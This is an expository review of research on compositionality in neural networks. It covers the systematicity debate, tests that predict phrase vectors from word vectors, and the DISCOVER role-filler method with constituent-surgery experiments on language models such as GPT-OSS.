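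In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published 1990) objected that these are not real constituents. When a symbolic machine has A&B on its tape, A is physically there and can trigger the machine's next step. Philosophers say that A is "tokened", in a sense unrelated to the tokens a language model reads. In the tensor product code for "cats chase dogs", only the sum is physically there. We can calculate the grid for "cats" as subject from that sum, but Fodor and McLaughlin argue that the grid cannot cause anything because it is not tokened.

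The worked example shows why the objection is serious. We built the rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) from "cats" as subject and "dogs" as object, but the same rows are also the sum of a filler (2, 0) in a role (1, 0) and a filler (0, 2) in a role (0, 1), so the four numbers alone give no reason to prefer our description.

Smolensky answers that the activities of individual units cause the network's behaviour, while the constituents belong to a higher-level description that explains why that behaviour is systematic. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, defends this division and argues that it accounts for systematicity without a classical symbol system. McLaughlin (1997), in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*, gave only a partial reply to one of Smolensky's papers. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still rejected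 the solution because he thought symbol trees merely encoded in a vector could not explain what a mind does.

Researchers can use interventions to make progress on language models without settling what "tokened" means. Suppose a researcher takes the code for "cats chase dogs", subtracts the grid for "cats" as subject, and adds the grid for "dogs" as subject. The rows become (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and unbinding either role gives "dogs". If the rest of the network behaves as though the input were "dogs chase dogs", and similar edits work for other words and roles, the role-filler pair has an effect in the same sense as anything else researchers patch. The competing description in terms of (1, 0) and (0, 1) would not predict which edits produce sensible sentences. If the edits fail, the tensor product is only a way of describing the vector, and Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint holds for that network.

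They also demanded that systematicity follow from the architecture as a matter of natural law, which no such experiment can show. In their view, a network that merely happens to be systematic does not explain systematicity. The cognitive scientist Hadley replied that this standard is either so strong that symbol systems also fail it or weak enough for some networks to meet. A symbolic machine could store "John loves the girl" as a single unanalysed symbol, and it would be no more systematic than the phrase book. Either kind of system is systematic because of how it uses its constituents, which the architecture alone does not guarantee.

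### Three positions on symbols and networks

McCoy and colleagues distinguish three positions in this debate. Eliminativists hold that the success of neural networks allows us to drop symbols from theories of the mind. They accept that symbolic descriptions may be roughly right about some behaviour, but deny that they describe the processes that produce it. Implementationalists, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. On this view, the symbolic theory explains thought, and the network explains how a brain or computer carries it out.

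Limitivism, Smolensky's own position, lies between these two. On this view, networks approach symbol systems in some limit but in practice realise them only approximately. McCoy and colleagues, who favour limitivism, leave open whether the limit involves more training, larger networks, greater numerical precision or something else. Smolensky wanted more than an implementation because a network that merely implemented a symbolic AI system would be just as brittle as that system, though it might be faster and survive hardware faults better.

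If eliminativists are right, a role-filler code should fit a language model's vectors poorly, or edits based on it should not change the model's answers in the expected way. Implementationalists should expect such edits to work essentially every time, and limitivists should expect them to work often but not always. Occasional failures could also come from noise in a network that does implement a symbol system, or from a researcher's wrong guess about the roles, so an imperfect score favours limitivism only weakly. McCoy and colleagues accept that the deviations might be noise, but they suspect that some are useful because they let a network combine rule-like structure with the fuzzier, statistical side of language.

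## Predicting a phrase's vector from the vectors of its words

Editing a role-filler code requires a guess about the roles, but a simpler test needs only a model's vectors for two expressions and for the phrase they form. Let r(a) and r(b) be the vectors for "red" and "car", and r(ab) the vector for "red car". A researcher looks for a function f, the same for every phrase, that brings f(r(a), r(b)) as close as possible to r(ab). The remaining distance measures how far the phrase departs from local composition, in which a phrase's vector depends only on its immediate parts.

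### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, turned this idea into a general measure called tree reconstruction error. To use it, a researcher chooses a distance measure and a rule for combining vectors, such as addition, then searches for the word vectors whose combinations come closest to the phrase vectors the model produces. For longer phrases, the researcher applies the rule repeatedly, following the tree that shows how the words group. The error is the average remaining distance between the combined vectors and the model's phrase vectors.

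Suppose a model's vectors are (3, 1) for "red car", (1, 3) for "blue car", (4, 2) for "red ball" and (2, 4) for "blue ball". Adding the word vectors red = (2, 0), blue = (0, 2), car = (1, 1) and ball = (2, 2) reproduces all four phrase vectors with zero error. Replacing "red" with "blue" always changes the phrase's vector by (−2, 2). If "blue ball" were (2, 8) instead, this replacement would change the vector by (−2, 2) for cars but (−2, 6) for balls, and no choice of word vectors to add could bring the average error below 1.

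The result depends on which rules the researcher allows. Andreas proves that if no two phrases have the same analysis into parts, some rule always gives an error of zero. That rule can be a lookup table with an entry for each phrase, such as (3, 1) for "red" and "car". A low error is therefore informative only if f is simple or also works on phrases that were not used to fit it.

Liu and Neubig kept the model's own vectors for the parts and fitted only the function. These are the main forms they compared:

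| Form | Prediction for the phrase | What the researcher fits |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | r(a) + r(b) | nothing |
| Linear | α r(a) + β r(b) | two numbers |
| Affine | α r(a) + β r(b) + c | two numbers and a fixed vector c |
| MLP | output of a small network that receives both vectors | all the network's weights |

Addition ignores order, so it gives "law school" and "school law" the same vector. The linear and affine forms can give them different vectors if α and β differ. In an experiment where order mattered, Andreas multiplied each part by its own matrix before adding. The role-filler formula does the same when the roles are fixed.

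### Early evidence of words without much composition

Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, examined how much a phrase's vector reflects beyond the words in it, though they did not fit a function. For five models, including BERT and RoBERTa, they compared the similarity of two phrases' vectors with similarity ratings from people. Over 3,345 pairs of phrases, the vector similarities matched the ratings well, especially when the phrase vector was an average over the phrase's tokens.

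They then kept only the 410 pairs in which the two phrases had the same words in opposite orders. The correlation often fell to about zero, and it stayed below 0.3 even when the phrases appeared in full sentences. A model that only added up fixed word vectors would treat the two phrases in each pair as identical, but people rated "adult female" and "female adult" 0.81 out of 1 for similarity and "law school" and "school law" only 0.38.

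In a second test, a classifier had to recognise paraphrases from the vectors of two phrases. It did very well until Yu and Ettinger fixed the word overlap at half for every pair, after which the best accuracy was around 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. One of their examples pairs "communication infrastructure" with "telecommunications infrastructure", which is a paraphrase, and with "data infrastructure", which is not. Comparing "communication" with the word that replaces it should help the classifier even without composition. The low score may therefore reflect a weak classifier as well as missing phrase meaning, so the reversed pairs are better evidence for their conclusion that these models represented words faithfully but composed them very little.

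### Vectors crowded into a cone

Liu and Neubig ran the fitting test on 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English texts annotated with sentence structure. They split each phrase in two according to its syntax tree, then took vectors for the whole phrase and for each part from the last layer of BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2. Each vector was either the vector of one special token that can draw on the whole input or the average of all the token vectors. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

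The affine function generally came closest. In BERT, it predicted the vector for "green eggs and ham" as 12 times the vector for "green eggs" plus 20 times the vector for "and ham", plus the fixed vector. The right-hand part usually had the larger weight.

Raw cosine scores can be high even when a prediction ignores part of the phrase. On RoBERTa's single-token vectors, the affine function reached a cosine of 0.9995, but copying the vector of the left-hand part reached 0.9985. This is due to anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to lie within a narrow cone. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 because they share a large first number. If we subtract the shared part, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions.

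The same weakness can make a useless code look compositional. Andreas trained pairs of networks to describe objects to each other in codes they developed during training. In some pairs, the speaker sent the same message whatever the object was. Such a code is easy to reconstruct from parts, so its error is low, but its messages carry no information about the object.

To correct for anisotropy, Liu and Neubig divided the distance between the prediction and the right phrase by the distance between the prediction and a random phrase. A ratio of 1 means the prediction is no closer to the right phrase than to a random one. For RoBERTa's single-token vectors, the affine function had a ratio of 0.30, so anisotropy alone did not explain its success. However, copying the right-hand part also gave 0.30, and the two methods were similarly close for BERT. The affine function did clearly better with GPT-2's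 averaged vectors, at 0.35 against 0.42.

Copying probably works because of how the treebank splits phrases. The most common types include phrases such as "in" plus "the marketplace" and "to" plus "be the enemy", where the right-hand part contains nearly all the words that matter. A function can predict the vectors of such phrases well without capturing much composition.

### Comparing the errors with human judgements

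If the fit measures how word meanings combine, it should be worse for idioms. Liu and Neubig collected 1,001 phrases, matching idioms with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical form and similar frequency. One match for "devil's advocate" was "Baker's town". Three people rated how far the meaning of each phrase follows from its parts.

The models' scores mostly correlated weakly, if at all, with these ratings. The highest rank correlation was 0.19, for RoBERTa's single-token vectors, and several were close to zero. In pairs where people found the idiom less compositional than its match, scores from the same vectors ranked the idiom as less compositional only about 60% of the time. RoBERTa's averaged vectors also placed "noble gas" closer to "noble" than to "gas", although a noble gas is a kind of gas.

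Andreas had found a somewhat stronger relation with an older kind of vector, in which each word or two-word phrase has one fixed vector that stays the same in every sentence. The correlation between reconstruction error and human ratings of noun compounds was −0.34, so phrases with larger errors tended to be rated less compositional. "Application form" and "polo shirt" had some of the smallest errors, and "lip service" and "nest egg" some of the largest. These results show that the test can detect something about meaning, but not that the older vectors were better, because the phrases and rating scales were different.

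### Newer embedding models

*How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) compares BERT with models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI that turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. The test set was 8,956 English compounds, such as "bookstore" and "hotdog". They predicted each compound's vector using addition, an MLP and ridge regression, a linear method in which each number in the predicted vector can depend on every number in both word vectors, with a penalty on large weights.

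Ridge regression fitted best, but plain addition came close. The average cosine for Google's model was 0.92 with regression and 0.85 with addition, and for OpenAI's model it was 0.77 and 0.61. BERT had the highest cosine, 0.93, so by this measure alone it would be the most compositional model.

Anisotropy again explains this. In BERT, even unrelated compounds have similar vectors, so a high cosine is weak evidence that a prediction is accurate. Nagar and colleagues compared each set of cosines with the cosines between random pairs of compounds, using a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. With ridge regression, the three newer models scored about 0.83 and BERT only 0.50. With addition, BERT fell to 0.29 while the others stayed above 0.81.

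Ridge regression, a linear method, beat the MLP, but this does not show that the true relation between words and compounds is linear. The MLP had to pass everything through a layer of 128 neurons before producing a vector of between 768 and 3,072 numbers, so its predictions could vary in at most 128 directions, a limit that ridge regression did not have.

Multiplying the two vectors element by element failed in every model. We should expect this if the individual axes of these vectors have no special meaning, as in the residual stream. The additive, linear and affine forms, unlike multiplication, work equally well however we rotate the axes. For the same reason, a good additive fit cannot show whether composition is localised in a few neurons or directions.

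Nagar and colleagues also invented 10,000 compounds, including "zoodough" and "widowrise", and found that the fit was about as good as for real ones. They infer that compositionality comes from the models' architecture and not from their training. The result shows that the models didn't have to memorise each compound, but training could still be responsible, since a model can learn from familiar compounds how to treat new ones. BERT is also a transformer but did poorly, and Nagar and colleagues list its training objective, tokeniser and size among the possible reasons.

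For the newer models, the additive fit correlated modestly with human ratings of how predictable a compound's meaning is, at 0.28 for Google, 0.23 for OpenAI and 0.22 for Mistral. The correlation for BERT was −0.11. The newer models' vectors reflect to some extent the difference between a predictable compound like "bookstore" and a less predictable one like "ladybird", but most of the variation in the fit has other causes.

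Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, dealt with anisotropy in another way. They labelled 2,458 sentences with the concepts they mentioned, such as location or film genre, and gave each concept a vector. They left out one combination of concepts at a time and predicted its vector by addition. In the example of cars and balls, leaving out "blue ball" would predict (1, 3) + (4, 2) − (3, 1) = (2, 4), which is correct. As a control, they shuffled the labels among the sentences. Shuffling leaves the vectors in the same cone, so anisotropy cannot explain any advantage of the real labels.

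Guo and colleagues found that the sentence vectors correlated significantly more with the real labels than with shuffled ones. The additive pattern grew stronger during training and in deeper layers, but weakened at the top layer. This is good evidence that the vectors encode which concepts a sentence mentions. A sum of concept labels leaves out how the concepts are related, so the test cannot show whether the vectors encode those relations too.

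### Adjectives and the inferences they allow

Addition also did well on 625 adjective-noun phrases, such as "red ball", that Nagar and colleagues built from colours, materials, and words for size and shape. With Google's model, the sum of the two word vectors had an average cosine of 0.92 with the phrase's vector. At that cosine, the component of the phrase vector perpendicular to the sum still has 39% of the vector's length. That component could contain whatever is specific to how a particular adjective changes its noun. The phrases also include no adjectives like "alleged", for which addition looks least plausible.

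Tests of inference are a more direct way to study such adjectives. Nagar and colleagues describe work by Danilo Carvalho and others on modifier consistency, which checks whether a model's vectors behave as Montague's theory predicts for each kind of adjective. The models showed some of the expected properties, but often inconsistently, especially with adjectives that do not work by overlap.

Dhar and colleagues, who found a gap between probes and answers in their work on red cars and small elephants, ran two more tests on the same twelve models. One used sentence pairs such as "The runner set a new record" and "The runner set a record", where the first implies the second. F1 scores ranged from 12.6 to 78.5, and the score of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 fell from 78.0 to 18.0 after training to follow instructions.

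These swings probably reflect changes in which answer the models favour more than changes in how well they understand adjectives. Three models scored exactly 78.49, which is what a model would score by always giving the more common answer if that answer were right about 85% of the time. A model that switched to favouring the other answer would lose most of its score, even if it understood the phrases as well as before.

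The other test has 45 sets of words such as "coat", "trenchcoat" and "turncoat". A trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat is a traitor. When asked which of the two was closer in meaning to "coat", the models chose correctly between 45% and 96% of the time.

As with the red cars and small elephants, probes gave more consistent results than the models' answers. On the sentences about records, the probes beat a random baseline in all twelve models. That baseline is easy to beat, because a probe could do so by learning only which answer was more common. Dhar and colleagues make no causal claim and suggest patching as a next step.

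### Why a good fit is not a mechanism

A formula can predict a phrase's vector even if the network never computes anything like that formula. The vector for "and ham" on its own comes from a separate run, and the model does not first produce it when reading "green eggs and ham". The affine function therefore relates the results of three runs and need not correspond to any step within one of them.

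Averaging over tokens makes the problem worse. If "red car" has one token per word and attention moves no information between them, each token has the same vector in the phrase as on its own, apart from any effect of position. The phrase's average is then exactly half of r(a) + r(b), and the additive fit is perfect. A network that never combined words would look perfectly compositional, and any information about "red" that attention added at "car" could show up as error.

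Liu and Neubig's results are consistent with this. Longer phrases fitted better in averaged vectors, where the correlation between length and fit was 0.71 to 0.79, compared with −0.07 to 0.17 in the same three models' single-token vectors. Splitting a long phrase in two leaves most words with the same neighbours, so their vectors probably change little, and the average of the whole stays close to a weighted average of the parts.

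Patching could show whether the formula captures the information that later layers use. A researcher could replace the model's vector for a phrase with the predicted one before those layers use it, and see whether the model draws the same inferences. As a control, the researcher should also patch in the vectors predicted for other phrases, since vectors in a narrow cone are all fairly close to one another. Success would show only that the predicted vector is good enough for the inferences tested. To learn how the network builds the vector, researchers would have to intervene on the attention heads and MLPs that produce it.

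A poor fit is just as ambiguous, because the model may still be combining the words by a sensible rule. For example, if the vectors for "small elephant" and "small town" reflect the usual sizes of elephants and towns, one fixed contribution from "small" will be wrong for at least one of them. Some earlier researchers therefore represented an adjective as a matrix that transforms the noun's vector, which is closer to Montague's idea of an adjective as a function. For an idiom, a poor fit is even desirable, because the phrase has a meaning that its parts don't supply.

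A phrase's meaning can also depend on context outside the phrase, as it does for a "really tall snowman". Dhar and colleagues left local composition out of their tests for this reason. They argue that a system can build meanings from parts while also using the wider structure of the sentence, so it can fail a test of local composition and still be compositional. Higher reconstruction error does not always mean worse generalisation either. Two of Andreas's invented codes had quite different reconstruction errors, 4.30 and 2.96, but the networks using them did about equally well on new combinations of objects, with scores of 0.61 and 0.59.

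## Evidence that trained models bind words to roles

McCoy and colleagues replaced a network's own vectors with ones predicted by the role-filler formula, W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, and checked whether the network still gave the right answers. They ran this test because a predicted vector can be close to the real one and still be useless to the network. The networks ranged from small ones trained on lists of letters to seven large language models, and none had the formula built in. If a network still answers correctly with the predicted vectors, it has probably learned something like role-filler binding in training.

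### How DISCOVER works

McCoy and colleagues call their method DISCOVER, short for "dissecting compositionality in vector representations". They explain it with a small recurrent network, a type that reads its input one item at a time. This one reverses lists of letters. Its first half, the encoder, turns a list such as Q M Z into a single vector, and its second half, the decoder, writes Z M Q from that vector alone. The vector must therefore contain both the letters and their order. The method has four steps:

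1. Choose the fillers and the roles. Here the fillers are letters, and the roles could be "first", "second" and "third".
2. Fit the formula to the encoder's vectors. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's vectors are as close as possible to the real ones.
3. Give the decoder the formula's vectors for new lists instead of the encoder's.
4. Count how often the decoder writes the whole list correctly.

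Each choice of roles is a hypothesis about how the network keeps track of order. McCoy and colleagues compared five such hypotheses, and the table shows the roles for Q M Z under each one.

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | Number of roles, for lists of up to six letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 6 |
| Right to left | 3rd from the end | 2nd from the end | last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | 1st and 3rd from the end | 2nd and 2nd from the end | 3rd and last | 21 |
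| Neighbours | at the start, before M | between Q and Z | after M, at the end | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | 1 |

The bag-of-words scheme gives Q M Z and Z M Q the same vector, so it should fail if the network represents order, and it did. Bidirectional roles gave the right output at least 99.98% of the time in each of ten copies of the network. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, which makes sense because the network has to write the last letter first, but left-to-right roles did poorly. The formula therefore does not fit the network under every choice of roles.

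McCoy and colleagues introduced DISCOVER in 2019 and applied it to recurrent networks. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues then developed a version that finds its own roles, and used the fitted formula to edit a network's vectors (*Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, 2019). The 2026 work goes back to roles that the researcher supplies, because its main question is how networks encode structure, not which roles they use.

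### Letter lists in four kinds of network

Reversal in a recurrent network could be a special case, so McCoy and colleagues added three more kinds of network and two more tasks, copying a list and interleaving letters from its two ends. One of the networks was a standard transformer, which has a separate vector for each letter and so may never need to put two letters in one vector. For this reason they also built a "bottleneck" transformer, whose decoder can use only the vector at the first position.

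Bidirectional roles worked for all twelve combinations of network and task. Average accuracy was 97.3% for the bottleneck transformer on reversal and above 99% for the other eleven. Bag-of-words roles failed for all twelve, but they did much better when the networks learned to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the input order doesn't matter. Networks seem to encode order mainly when the task requires it.

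A scheme with more roles has more numbers to fit, which could give it an unfair advantage. But the neighbours scheme has 729 roles and always did worse than the bidirectional scheme with 21. (It has a handicap of its own, since a few lists with repeated letters get identical codes.)

### What a full stop contains

A large language model has no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues used the vector at the full stop, the earliest position that can draw on every word. They took this vector from five layers in each of seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and GPT-OSS-20B, and trained a separate decoder to write out the preceding text from that vector alone.

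The decoders reproduced every sentence of the form "The spy helped the poet". They usually got more than 85% of noun lists right and more than half of the sentences with more varied syntax, where a single wrong word counted as a failure. A decoder can therefore recover much of each sentence from one token position.

The formula's vectors worked just as well for the simple sentences, with subject, verb and object as roles. In such sentences the subject is always the second word, so the result cannot show whether the model encodes grammar or position. The varied sentences separate the two, and in them roles based on position clearly beat roles based on a word's place in the syntax tree. Because the decoders had to write words in order, their task might have favoured position, so McCoy and colleagues trained new decoders to write out syntax trees instead. Roles based on position still did better,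 and they conclude that the full stop mostly encodes word order and that a decoder can work out the grammar from that.

Position also matters when probes reconstruct syntax trees from a model's vectors. Marcolli (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, finds that such probes recover some grammatical relations much better than others. The distance between the related words and the variety of words that can head the relation predict most of the difference. A fully abstract code for grammar should depend less on either factor.

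Decoding can be perfect even when the formula leaves much of the variation in the vectors unexplained. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted the same formula to the vectors at full stops after simple sentences in three language models. The lowest share of the variation it explained was a little over 60%, leaving up to 40% unexplained. For models designed to turn a sentence into one vector, it explained over 90%. The language model might use the unexplained part, even though a separate decoder can ignore it. As with any probe, these results also don't show whether the model uses the information that the decoder finds.

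### Why an idealised code is easier to decode

In the varied sentences, the decoders were more accurate with the formula's vectors than with the real ones, although they had trained only on the real ones. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy was 0.71 with the real vectors and 0.96 with the formula's.

Suppose a decoder has to tell "cats", (1, 1), from "dogs", (1, −1). Noise in the real vectors may sometimes turn "dogs" into (1, 0.2), which is closer to "cats". A decoder trained on many such vectors will still learn that a negative second number usually means "dogs", so it will decode the clean vector (1, −1) correctly.

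McCoy and colleagues think something similar happens here. They propose that the full stop's vector has an approximate role-filler structure, that the decoder learns to rely on this structure, and that the formula supplies an exact version of it. They take this as support for limitivism, the view that networks approximate symbol systems without fully becoming them.

Another possible explanation for the result is that the formula restores words that the model's own vector at the full stop has lost, since it builds its vector from every word in the sentence. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge in general that the formula can contain information that the network lacks. GPT-OSS also has little need to keep every word at the full stop, since later tokens can attend to the words directly. The jump to 0.96 is therefore good evidence that the decoder found a role-filler code in the real vectors, but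 weaker evidence that GPT-OSS falls short of a symbol system, because some of the missing words may be stored elsewhere.

### Replacing the input vectors of GPT-OSS

To test whether a language model uses such a code itself, McCoy and colleagues dropped the separate decoder and gave the formula's vectors back to GPT-OSS. They used six tasks: solving arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, solving syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting a sentence in three ways (into the passive, the present tense and a question). GPT-OSS got 76% of the syllogisms right, 94% of the passives and more than 96% on each of the other tasks.

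The role scheme that worked best assumes that each token's vector contains that token and every earlier one. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" would contain "The", "spy" and "helped". Each role combines the word's place in the structure with the place of the token whose vector contains it. "Spy" therefore has different roles at "helped" and "poet", so it can contribute something different to each vector. This resembles attention, where the information passed from one position to another can depend on both.

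McCoy and colleagues fitted one formula for each of GPT-OSS's 25 layers. They then replaced the vectors at every layer for every token that varied between problems, leaving only the fixed instructions and worked examples unchanged. The model still solved the tasks almost as well as before. The largest loss was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

Schemes in which each token's vector contained only that token did less well, which suggests that the information later positions hold about earlier words matters. Roles based on position did almost as well as roles based on syntax in the three rewriting tasks. The syntactic scheme also had slightly more roles in those tasks (1,130 against 993 in two of them), so its small lead is not strong evidence by itself. But in the syllogisms, the task-specific roles did better with fewer roles, 1,772 against 1,956.

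### Constituent surgery

In constituent surgery, a researcher subtracts one role-filler pair and adds another, as in the earlier "cats chase dogs" example. McCoy and colleagues made such edits to GPT-OSS's real vectors, using pairs from the fitted formula, and then let the model continue.

Take "The economists stopped the polite tourists", which GPT-OSS has to put into the present tense. To move "polite" from the object to the subject, we compute

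new vector = old vector − W(polite ⊗ object adjective) + W(polite ⊗ subject adjective).

The input text stays the same, but if the edit works, GPT-OSS will write "The polite economists stop the tourists". Editing one vector is not enough under the role scheme above, because other tokens' vectors also contain "polite" in one or both versions of the sentence. McCoy and colleagues therefore edited every vector that should differ between the two versions, across all layers.

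In this task, moving an adjective worked 98.0% of the time. Moving a relative clause worked 95.8% of the time and moving a prepositional phrase 89.2%, although both require changing many pairs. Edits that replaced a filler also did well. For example, changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and such edits succeeded 97.8% of the time. In the Python task, changing which function the program calls succeeded 95% of the time. The average success rate over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

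These edits are less prone to the inflated effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz found in distributed alignment search (DAS), because DISCOVER trains its vectors only to resemble the model's activations and does not reward large effects on the output.

Word position might still explain why the edits succeed. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences in which an adjective moves between the same word positions but different grammatical roles. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognises the librarian", moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from the fifth word to the eighth, and from a phrase about the subject to the object. In "The dancer recognises the popular tutor behind the librarian", moving "popular" to "librarian" also takes it from fifth to eighth, but from the object to a phrase about the object. If GPT-OSS encoded only position, the edit for one sentence would work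 on the other.

Edits worked 94% to 100% of the time on the sentences they belonged to. In 12 of 16 comparisons, they worked at most 7% of the time on the matching sentence from the other half of the pair. In the other four, all with relative clauses, they worked 38% to 61% of the time. GPT-OSS's vectors therefore encode grammatical roles, but may also encode some information about position. The full stop may be unusual in encoding mainly word order.

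### One position for the word, many for its role

McCoy and colleagues repeated the surgery on GPT-OSS, editing only the vectors at the word being changed. To turn "spy" into "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet", the full edit changes the vectors at "spy", the three words after it and the full stop, while the local edit changes only those at "spy".

Local edits worked almost as well as full edits when they changed which word filled a role, but their accuracy dropped substantially when they changed a word's role. McCoy and colleagues infer that GPT-OSS stores a word's identity mostly at that word's own position and spreads information about structure over more positions.

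This is the most direct evidence so far on whether binding is localised, and the results differ for a word and its role. After a local edit from "spy" to "astronaut", the vectors at "helped" and "poet" still contain traces of "spy", but GPT-OSS mostly writes "astronaut". It seems to retrieve the word from its original position. However, the vector at the word itself is not enough to determine its role.

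The result does not show that a role needs many positions. In the sense used for other parts of a network, a role is distributed only if no small set of positions is enough, and the experiment compared only editing the word's own position with editing all the relevant ones. Editing "polite" and the two nouns might work nearly as well as the full edit. Editing the role at "polite" alone also creates a contradiction, because the vector there now marks "polite" as describing the subject while the vector at "tourists" still marks "polite" as describing the object. The model may fail because of this conflict, even if it normally reads the role from one position.

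The surgery is weaker evidence about the other senses of "distributed". Each edit changes every number in the vector, but this means little because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. A single pair is localised in terms of directions, because it always adds the same vector at a given layer and token position. The whole code could still take up many directions. The formula for GPT-OSS used filler vectors of 100 numbers and role vectors of 50, which gives a grid of 5,000 numbers, more than the 2,880 in the model's vectors.

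In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) looked for roles in a small subspace of the residual stream. The subspace consists of directions that each make the model more likely to produce a certain word, so reading it gives a list of the concepts the model is processing. They used sentences in which, for example, a doctor treats someone or someone treats the doctor, and balanced word order and sentence type so that neither predicted the role. In three models, linear probes on the whole residual stream identified the role almost perfectly, but probes on the small subspace did worse than probes on a random subspace of the same size.

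Removing the ten most active of these directions for each sentence damaged binding specifically in only one of the three models, Gemma-3-27B-IT. The directions that best indicate which concepts are present are therefore mostly not the ones that encode who did what, though some other small subspace might encode it. These probes do not depend on the tensor product formula, so they are independent evidence that the residual stream contains roles.

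Constituent surgery cannot show which layers or components matter, because McCoy and colleagues edited the layers together and did not switch off or replace any attention heads or MLPs. A single head might still be mostly responsible for encoding, in the representation of "tourists", that "polite" describes it.

### Pairs that the formula has never seen

All the results so far are compatible with the unsystematic code that Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to, in which "cats as subject" and "cats as object" have unrelated vectors. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, DISCOVER can fit such a code very well by learning each filler-role pair separately, and the edits would work too.

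McCoy and colleagues ruled it out by leaving some pairs out of the data used to fit the formula. For example, the data might include the letter C in every position except the third. To predict the vector for a list with C in third place, the formula has to combine values fitted to C in other positions with values fitted to other letters in third place. This can work only if the network itself represents C and third place consistently.

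To judge the results, they calculated how well an unsystematic code could do. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and the formula's training data never had A, C or D in these positions. At best, the decoder places M, Q and W correctly and fills the other three positions with A, C and D in random order. Only one of the 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders is right, so its chance of success is 1/6. With n unseen letter-position pairs, the chance is 1/n!, which is 1/2 for two pairs and 1/24 for four.

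For larger numbers of unseen pairs, the formula beat this baseline in all the letter networks except the standard transformer that interleaved lists. It also beat the baseline for full stops in all seven language models, apart from some of their first layers, and for GPT-OSS on five of the six tasks. McCoy and colleagues tuned the method for GPT-OSS on examples with two unseen pairs each. On those examples, accuracy was 94% for syllogisms and about 100% for the Python programs and the three rewriting tasks.

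Arithmetic was the exception, at 43% on the tuning examples, below the baseline of 50%. Chance is actually above 50%, because swapping two numbers that are multiplied together doesn't change the answer. GPT-OSS may represent the numbers in these problems less systematically than words. The test may also be harder for arithmetic, since it withholds three digits from each position, leaving few others for fitting the formula. McCoy and colleagues point out that noise could also explain a failure, so this result does not show that GPT-OSS lacks systematic binding in arithmetic.

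Good results on this test often depended on a penalty that pushes the formula to use fewer dimensions. In the three language models used to tune the penalty for full stops, accuracy on unseen pairs was 0% without it and 86% to 90% with it. A control with two artificial encoders makes it unlikely that the penalty creates the systematicity it is supposed to detect. One encoder used a tensor product code, and the other gave each pair its own random vector. DISCOVER fitted both well on pairs it had seen, but on unseen pairs it succeeded with the tensor product code and failed completely with the random vectors.

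The test withholds pairs only from the formula, so they may have appeared many times in the language model's training data. The test therefore shows that the model encodes familiar pairs systematically, but not that it can handle new ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might develop this systematic code only for combinations it was trained on.

### The same formula in other methods

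If role-filler codes are common in language models, they should also explain why other methods of studying the models work. Zhang and McCoy derived several of these methods from the formula and tested the derivations. A linear probe for the subject of a sentence, for example, should perform the same operation as unbinding the subject role. They calculated probes from a fitted formula, without training them, and largely matched the accuracy of trained probes. The probes for subject and object used the same word vectors, which suggests that a word's codes in different roles have something in common.

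Zhang and McCoy also used the formula for patching. One prompt says that the linguist will see the student, another says that the actor will, and the model has to repeat who will see the student. Ordinary patching needs the activations from both prompts. Zhang and McCoy used the activations from one prompt and the formula to predict how the other prompt's activations would differ. Across all layers and token positions, the effects of their patches correlated with those of ordinary patches at 0.9998 or higher in OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS.

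The match is impressive, but an unsystematic code could produce it too. If the model had one arbitrary vector for "linguist as subject" and another for "actor as subject", the formula could be fitted to the difference between them and predict the patch just as well. The main patching test also used a single sentence template, with roles set by hand. Tests on unseen pairs are better evidence for binding. In a small test of this kind by Zhang and McCoy, the formula generalised to pairs left out of its training.

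McCoy and colleagues speculate that the brain might also use role-filler codes, partly because language models' vectors predict brain activity quite well. Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, describes a brain-imaging study which suggests that people and language models differ in how they represent two sentences that share all their words but swap the roles, such as one in which a dog bites a man and one in which the man bites the dog. Both could still bind words to roles, but the study is a reason not to assume that they do it in the same way.

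### What the formula leaves out

DISCOVER requires the researcher to guess the roles, and a good fit does not show that the guess is exactly right. Bidirectional roles would perfectly fit a network that counts only from the left, because they include the position from the left. For GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues assumed the same roles at every layer, although different layers probably encode different things. Their results are much better evidence that the model uses some role-filler code than that it uses these particular roles.

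The inputs were also unusually simple. The sentences came from small grammars, with nouns such as "spy" and "poet", and in the GPT-OSS tasks every word was a single token. A short conventional program could solve all six tasks perfectly. Ordinary text has idioms, ambiguous sentences and words whose role is unclear, and nobody has shown that the formula works as well on such text.

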